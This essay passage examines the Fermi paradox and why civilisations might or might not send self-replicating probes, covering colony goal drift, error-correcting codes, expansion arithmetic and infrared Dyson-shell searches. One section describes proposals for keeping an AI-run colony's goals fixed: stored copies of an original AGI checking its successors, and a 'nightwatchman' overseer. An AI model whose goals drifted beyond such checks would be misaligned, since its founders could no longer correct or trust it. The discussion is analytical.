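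An agent at home that depends on a colony's reports or cargo will notice if they stop. An impartial agent needs nothing sent back, but it depends on what the colony does without supervision. Even if the colony were at Alpha Centauri, a response from home to a bad decision would arrive at least 8.7 years after the colony made it.

Let *q* be the chance that the colony keeps its original goal. Let *w* be the value of its resources if the goal changes, on a scale where 1 is as good as the sender hoped, 0 is worthless and −1 is as bad as the original plan was good. The expected value of each unit of the colony's resources is then

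*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*

If a changed colony is worthless but harmless, the risk has little effect on the decision. With an *R* of 10¹⁵ and no discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would still give an expected return of a thousand times what the agent put in. But if *w* is −1, sending is worthwhile only if *q* is above a half, and if *w* is −0.1, only if *q* is above about 9 per cent. The sender therefore has much more to fear from a colony that does harm, for example by creating minds that suffer, than from one that loses interest in its task.

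Copying errors can change a probe's goals. If crossing the galaxy takes 5,000 generations of probes, fewer than about one copy in 7,000 must change the goals for a line of probes to have an even chance of keeping them. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors would accumulate until the probes broke down. Any self-replicating system has parts of limited accuracy, and he argues that with finite resources and lifespans, even the best design eventually breaks down this way. He expects probes to occupy only a small sphere around each civilisation. If he is right, an impartial agent would gain far fewer stars, but could still reach the nearest ones.

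Ellery replies that several layers of error-correcting codes would prevent both this breakdown and any evolution of the probes' goals. A simple code keeps several copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If the goals take up a gigabyte, each generation miscopies one bit in a million, and the probe keeps seven copies, the chance of even one uncorrected error in 5,000 generations is about one in 700 million. This assumes that errors are independent, which they would not be if a fault in the copying machine damaged all seven copies. The code also protects only the instructions, so the colony would have to check its machines separately.

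Tipler proposed building the restrictions in so deeply that a mutated probe would never start working. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This number is calculated from the program and almost always changes if the program does. With a 64-bit checksum, a randomly altered program has about one chance in 2 × 10¹⁹ of passing. Wiley expects a mission to the whole galaxy to involve about 100 billion copies. Even if every copy were faulty, it would be very unlikely that any passed.

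Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations, much as many human cells can divide only a limited number of times. If each probe makes two copies in every generation and keeps operating, the number of probes triples each time, and 24 generations would be enough to produce one for every star in the galaxy. But if each generation travelled only 20 light-years, the probes would spread no further than 480 light-years. To cross the galaxy in 24 generations, each probe would have to travel about 4,000 light-years, so the limit works only for probes that can survive very long journeys.

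None of these methods prevents a mind from changing its goals through learning. Even if its original program were copied perfectly, its experience could lead it to different goals, as Cannell expected of distant groups. A program that never learns would avoid this but might be unable to run a colony.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies advanced AI, describes a way to combine learning with fixed goals, drawing on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman. The founders would write down what they want and build an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, to enforce it. They would store copies of the original machine in several places. As its successors learned, the colony could restart the original to check that the successors still had the same goals.

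Nobody has built a machine whose goals we could trust for so long. The original machine can check its successors only if it can understand them, and they may know far more than it does. It would also have to apply old instructions to situations the founders never imagined.

Forethought also proposes putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe, an overseer that would stop colonists from carrying out prohibited activities on a set list. It would probably need to audit how the colonists use their computers. Legitimate authorities could change its instructions later, for instance after a vote, so the founders would not have to settle everything before launch.

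New instructions could even reach some of the colonies that can never signal home. A probe travelling at half the speed of light could found a colony seven billion light-years away. Under Olson's formula, that colony is too distant to report back. Messages sent from home during the billions of years after the launch could still reach it, though the senders would never learn whether it had obeyed.

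The better these methods work, the more it matters that the original goals are right, because a colony that cannot change its goals cannot correct a mistake in them. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation unsure of its values might hedge, especially if it could not renegotiate the plan after launch. It could instruct its colonies to pursue several ideas of what is good and to leave room for the goals of any other civilisations they meet.

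## Whether every agent would stay at home

Many agents may do best to keep their probes at home. But if even a few expand, their descendants could end up with nearly all the resources, whatever the majority prefers.

### One expander in a million

Several of Cannell's readers raised this objection in 2011. One argued that what most minds want has almost no bearing on whether expansion will happen, because the future will belong to those who leave. Another responded to Cannell's idea that fast minds would split into isolated cultures. If each of the 126 billion acres of the Earth's surface had its own culture, this reader would be surprised if none of them ever launched a probe.

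Suppose a million civilisations use one star each, and all but one stay at home. The exception settles new stars, doubling the number it holds every century. After 20 centuries it has about 1.05 million stars, slightly more than all the others combined. After 27 centuries it has 134 million, or 99.3 per cent of the stars in use.

Distance would slow the expander down. At the density Hart found near the Sun, a million stars fill a sphere with a radius of about 430 light-years. Travelling from the centre to the edge at a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 4,300 years, which is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy. If the expander eventually took every unused star among the Milky Way's 250 billion, it would have 99.9996 per cent of them.

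The same thing could happen within one civilisation. A faction with a millionth of a Sun-like star's output would collect enough energy for the ten-tonne probe in 0.07 seconds. After 54 years, its colony at Alpha Centauri would have a whole star's output, giving the faction as much energy as everyone at home combined.

If *N* agents decide independently and each has a probability ε of launching, the chance that none of them launches is

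(1 − ε)^*N* ≈ *e*^(−ε*N*)

If each agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying at home, the chance that nobody leaves is 37 per cent for a thousand agents and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ for a million. For there to be an even chance that all million stay, each agent's chance of launching must be less than one in 1.4 million.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that agents decide independently. Replying to a similar objection in 2015, Cannell argued that physics is the same for every civilisation, so they should all develop along the same technological path. We don't know what that path is, but that doesn't mean civilisations take different ones. If physics made colonies useless, nobody would build them, however many civilisations there were.

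But physics does not determine what agents want. A critic asked Cannell why none of trillions of civilisations would find a use for the spare matter around other stars, and Cannell accepted that some expansion was likely unless technology reached its final stage very quickly. He thought civilisations would probably never leave their home planets if they left the visible universe about 100 years after reaching our level, as a fast version of the transcension hypothesis predicts. If it took them 1,000 years, he expected them to send a few probes, which would be enough for expansion if the probes could copy themselves.

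### An authority that forbids launches

One of Cannell's readers allowed an exception for a "singleton", a single authority so dominant that nobody can defy it. It could forbid launches and enforce the ban even after a probe had left. An interceptor travelling twice as fast as the probe could leave nearly 22 years later and still catch it before Alpha Centauri, if somebody had tracked the probe.

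The authority would also have to last. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of losing control in any century, it would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for 100 million years, about a hundredth of the age of the galaxy. Lasting that long would be even harder in a world of very fast minds, which Cannell doubted any single government could hold together.

A ban at one star does not bind civilisations at other stars. To enforce it there, the authority would need machines nearby, so it would itself have to expand. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build probes that hunt self-replicating ones. Kipping (2026) reports in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that Forgan later found such hunters would not greatly reduce the number of probes.

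Ellery reaches a similar conclusion from a standard model of predators and prey, in which the two populations rise and fall with a period of

*T* = 2π√(τ₁τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the replication times of the probes and the hunters. If both are 100 years, the cycle lasts about 630 years. In a small region, the hunters might still wipe out the probes at a low point in the cycle, but probes from elsewhere could settle the region again.

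### Colonies as rivals and targets

A colony with its own star could soon be as powerful as home, and its goals might have changed by then. Sagan and Newman based their warning about runaway machines on a calculation that, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), showed the descendants of one self-replicating probe could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within two million years if nothing limited their growth. Starting from ten tonnes, this takes about 125 doublings, or one every 16,000 years.

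In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler replied that the fear of losing control applies equally to our biological descendants. He is right that staying at home does not prevent rivals from appearing. But rivals at home have to share one planetary system, where the authorities can reach them within hours. A colony has a star to itself, and anything sent from home takes decades to arrive.

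The danger is a good reason not to launch, but a careless agent may ignore it. A careful agent that expects somebody else's machines to fill the galaxy anyway may decide to settle the nearest stars first.

Expansion could also attract an attack. A ten-tonne craft that hit its target at a tenth of light speed without braking would release about as much energy as 1,100 megatons of TNT. A civilisation that feared this would try not to be noticed.

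But a launch is a small part of what an enemy could see, because it is brief and a Dyson shell gives off heat for as long as it operates. The fear of attack is therefore at least as strong an argument against building a huge computer around the home star as against sending a probe. It may even be a reason to spread out, because an enemy can destroy a civilisation in one place more easily than one with many hidden colonies.

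### Ćirković's city-states

Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that advanced civilisations are more likely to stay compact than to expand. He compares two simplified models. An "empire-state" spreads through the galaxy and keeps increasing its resources and population. A "city-state" stays in its own planetary system, perhaps making some use of neighbouring ones, and concentrates on doing everything, especially computing, as efficiently as possible.

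His main argument is that advanced civilisations would have less motive to expand than humans had. Humans spread across the Earth partly because natural selection favours organisms that reproduce and fill new habitats. He expects advanced civilisations to consist of machines or uploaded minds, which would no longer have these biological reasons to expand. They could satisfy more of their wishes by reshaping a digital world than a physical one.

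Ćirković also thinks a civilisation would need other stars less than we might expect. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and he points out that the gravitational field of a dead star offers at least ten times as much. A civilisation that could use this energy might stay at home long after its star stopped shining. However, other dead stars offer the same kind of energy, so an agent that wanted more would have a stronger reason to collect them.

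He also objects that conquest takes a lot of resources if others resist, that colonists might destroy life on other planets, and that a government could turn the forces it built for conquest against its own citizens. He adds that human history has had many more city-states than empires, though he calls this his weakest argument. The same history can support the other side, since empires absorbed many of the cities that preferred to remain small.

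Ćirković may be right about what is typical, but among self-replicating probes, natural selection would favour those that spread, even if every other civilisation had lost interest in growth. He mentions Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire, but containment would face the same difficulty as any ban that must be enforced at other stars.

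His city-states also send probes, though these do not build colonies. He expects the city-states to watch the galaxy closely with tiny instruments and monitors, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. This is a reason to doubt that compact civilisations would rely on computing alone.

### Insurance and territory

Some reasons for sending a colonising probe have nothing to do with information. One is to make sure that something survives if a disaster destroys home. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives a simple condition for when this is worthwhile:

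*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is how much the civilisation values surviving and preserving its knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the backup, in the same unit as *V*.

The condition assumes that the backup will work. If it has a probability *q* of surviving and preserving what matters, the left side becomes *pqV*. Suppose humanity valued its survival at only 1,000 years of its energy production, and the probe took three days' worth. A backup that was certain to work would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above about one in 120,000. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the threshold would be one in 1,200. For a civilisation that collected all its star's light, the probe would take such a small share of its energy that almost any risk of disaster would justify sending it.

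Shulman noted that isolated bases in Antarctica or under the sea would, for a long time, be cheaper and more effective insurance than a distant colony. A colony at Alpha Centauri would protect against a war that spread across the Solar System, but a supernova close enough to harm one system would probably harm the other too. The colony would also not help the people who died at home, so it would appeal only to an agent that cares about the survival of its species, its knowledge or its goals.

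Another reason to send probes is to stop somebody else from taking the same resources. If two civilisations 100 light-years apart start expanding at the same time, each at a tenth of light speed, their frontiers meet halfway. If one waits 500 years, the other gets 75 of the 100 light-years between them. If it waits 1,000 years, its rival's frontier reaches its home.

An agent that has no use for distant stars may still want to keep a powerful rival away from them. A colony serves this purpose even if it never sends anything home, as long as it can defend its position. If each agent fears that another will launch first, all may launch even though they would all have preferred to stay at home.

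### What the argument would have to explain

To answer the Fermi paradox, the information-return argument would have to meet Hart's requirement and cover every faction in every civilisation. But it gives agents no reason to stay at home if they want more people, a backup or a buffer against rivals. Kipping cites Wright and colleagues, who use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that depend on everyone behaving alike.

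The Fermi paradox may not need an explanation of this kind. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes largely from a mistake in handling uncertainty. Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of planets with life and how long civilisations last. People usually insert a single best guess for each factor, although some are almost unknown.

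Their simplest example has nine factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for all nine, intelligent life arises at one star in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we choose each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, 21 per cent of the galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of that average. In half the trials, the expected number of civilisations is below about nine.

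Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then randomly combined published estimates of the real factors. The median result was 100 civilisations in the galaxy and the mean was 53 million, but there was a 30 per cent chance that the expected number was below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10 per cent. These figures show how far the published guesses disagree, and the guesses may all be wrong. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the true uncertainty about the origin of life is far larger than the range of published estimates suggests.

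Their result leaves the information-return argument with less to explain, though it does not show that the argument is false. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and that if we are not, there is a 1 per cent chance that every other civilisation stays at home. If we would have noticed any expansion, the absence of visitors raises the probability that we are alone to about 98 per cent. Even if the chance that they all stay at home were 10 per cent, the figure would be 81 per cent. The argument becomes the better explanation for the absence of visitors only if we already think it quite likely that every civilisation would follow it.

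### Probes from other galaxies

Kipping extends the problem beyond the Milky Way. In his model, a galaxy occasionally launches a wave of self-replicating machines, or something similar, which spreads in all directions at a constant speed. When the wave reaches another galaxy, that galaxy no longer produces observers like us. The fraction of galaxies filled by today is

*f* = 1 − *e*^(−*k*λ)

where λ is the rate at which waves begin in each galaxy. The constant *k* depends on their speed, how long ago they could first have started, how many galaxies there are and how the universe has expanded.

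| Speed of the waves | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 7.3 billion years | One in 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1*c* | 4.5 billion years | One in a million galaxies |
| Almost *c* | 4.5 billion years | One in a billion galaxies |

The unfilled share of the universe falls exponentially with the number of launches, so filling 99.9 per cent takes only about ten times as many launches as filling half. If a typical galaxy had produced 1,000 civilisations able to launch, and their probes travelled at a tenth of light speed, one launch per billion civilisations would be enough to fill half the universe. Expansionist civilisations could therefore fill much of the universe even if they are very rare, as Ćirković concludes.

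Agents that want information have little reason to cross between galaxies, since they would wait millions of years for a report. But the waves in Kipping's model can continue for any reason, including simple copying. The model does not cover probes that arrive and leave the planets alone.

Our own existence is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the waves prevent observers from arising, all observers will be in regions that the waves have not reached, however rare those regions are. Some philosophers would give more weight to theories that predict more observers. Kipping notes that if civilisations and waves become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to λ*e*^(−*k*λ), which is greatest when 63 per cent of the universe is full. Launches are then frequent enough to imply many civilisations but still leave room for them. He acknowledges that nobody has a settled theory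 of how to reason about such cases.

We might be able to see a slow wave coming. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a wave that starts 100 million light-years away and travels at a tenth of light speed takes a billion years to reach us, but its first light arrives after 100 million. We would have 900 million years to notice it, if it visibly changed the galaxies it passed through. If it travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, we would have about a million years.

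### The search for waste heat

Astronomers have searched for the infrared radiation that Dyson shells would give off. Ivliev describes one survey, G-HAT, which used data from the infrared satellite WISE to look for whole galaxies where civilisations had turned the starlight into heat. It found no obvious cases.

Searches of individual stars have produced candidate Dyson shells. Contardo and Hogg reported 54 in 2024, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). That year, Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) and found seven small red stars whose unusually strong infrared radiation matched what a partial Dyson shell at 100 to 300 kelvins would emit.

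However, dust around a star produces a similar signal, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes. A distant galaxy behind the star can produce it too, because WISE could not separate objects that are very close together in the sky. One such alignment for every 700,000 stars would explain all seven candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports an estimate by Blain that dusty galaxies are common enough for this. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) presents detailed images of a radio source near one candidate, called G. The source is probably a background galaxy.

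Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have settled two of the cases. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E and found that a galaxy within about one arcsecond of each star was producing the extra infrared light. In a companion paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied the seven stars and three similar ones. The stars looked normal, with no clear signs of the youth that would explain a thick disk of dust. Apart from the two galaxies, they still had no clear explanation for the infrared light, and suggested further observations with Webb or the ALMA radio telescope.

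These searches also test the idea that everyone stays at home, because a computer powered by a Dyson shell gives off heat whether or not its owners launch a probe. If a million civilisations had each partly enclosed a star, and were spread evenly among the Milky Way's stars, the Hephaistos sample should contain about 20 of them. If the search could recognise them all and every candidate turned out to be natural, there would almost certainly be far fewer than a million. With 50,000 such civilisations, the sample should contain only one, so we would learn little from finding none.

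But the search would miss some shells. A completely enclosed star would be too faint in visible light to enter the sample. A shell at 30 kelvins would emit most strongly at about 100 micrometres, far beyond WISE's longest band, at 22 micrometres. Cannell's cold computers would be even harder to find.

### Computing at home and sending probes anyway

Ivliev, an independent researcher, argues that a civilisation does not have to choose between computing and expansion. It could do nearly all its computing at home and still use a tiny part of its resources for probes. It would reject probes completely only if it believed that more computing at home is always worth more than a backup, however few resources the backup needs.

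He considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. It would need 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers in nine hours to one square kilometre of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A civilisation that launched one each year could send probes to 10,000 nearby stars in 10,000 years. The probes together would have only a tenth of the kinetic energy of the ten-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri.

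If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. Ivliev expects them to use little power, avoid planets with life and stop copying themselves when they reach a set limit. He also assumes the senders could shut them down. But an order to a probe 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, so the limits would have to work without orders from the senders.

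Ivliev concludes that at least one civilisation with this technology would have used it, because sending a probe takes few resources. Since we have found no probes, he thinks that no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever developed the technology. The difficult step could be anywhere before that, from the origin of life to the safe control of advanced machines.

A weakness in his inference is that if the probes are small, inactive and hard to find, our failure to find any is poor evidence that they are not here. He accepts that they could be here, but considers their absence a simpler explanation. To test this, he suggests searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits in the Solar System for small artefacts.

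Several observations could help to separate these views:

| Observation | What it would support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A Dyson shell around one star and none around its neighbours | A civilisation that computes at home | It may have sent small probes, or may launch later |
| Dyson shells around many neighbouring stars | Large-scale expansion | Dust or background galaxies could look similar |
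| An old artefact on the Moon or an asteroid | Quiet expansion | Its makers may have sent only a single explorer |
| Nothing, even in very sensitive searches | No advanced civilisations nearby | Cold computers could remain hidden |

Even two neighbouring shells would be strong evidence that one civilisation had spread from star to star. If a million civilisations had arisen independently at random stars and each had enclosed one star, the chance of finding a second shell among the 100 stars nearest to the first would be only about 0.04 per cent.

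A galaxy where everyone stays at home is much harder to tell from one where nobody else exists, because a search for artefacts in the Solar System should find nothing in either case. Astronomers would have to detect the computers themselves, by their heat or through Cannell's suggested search for unusually cold planets.
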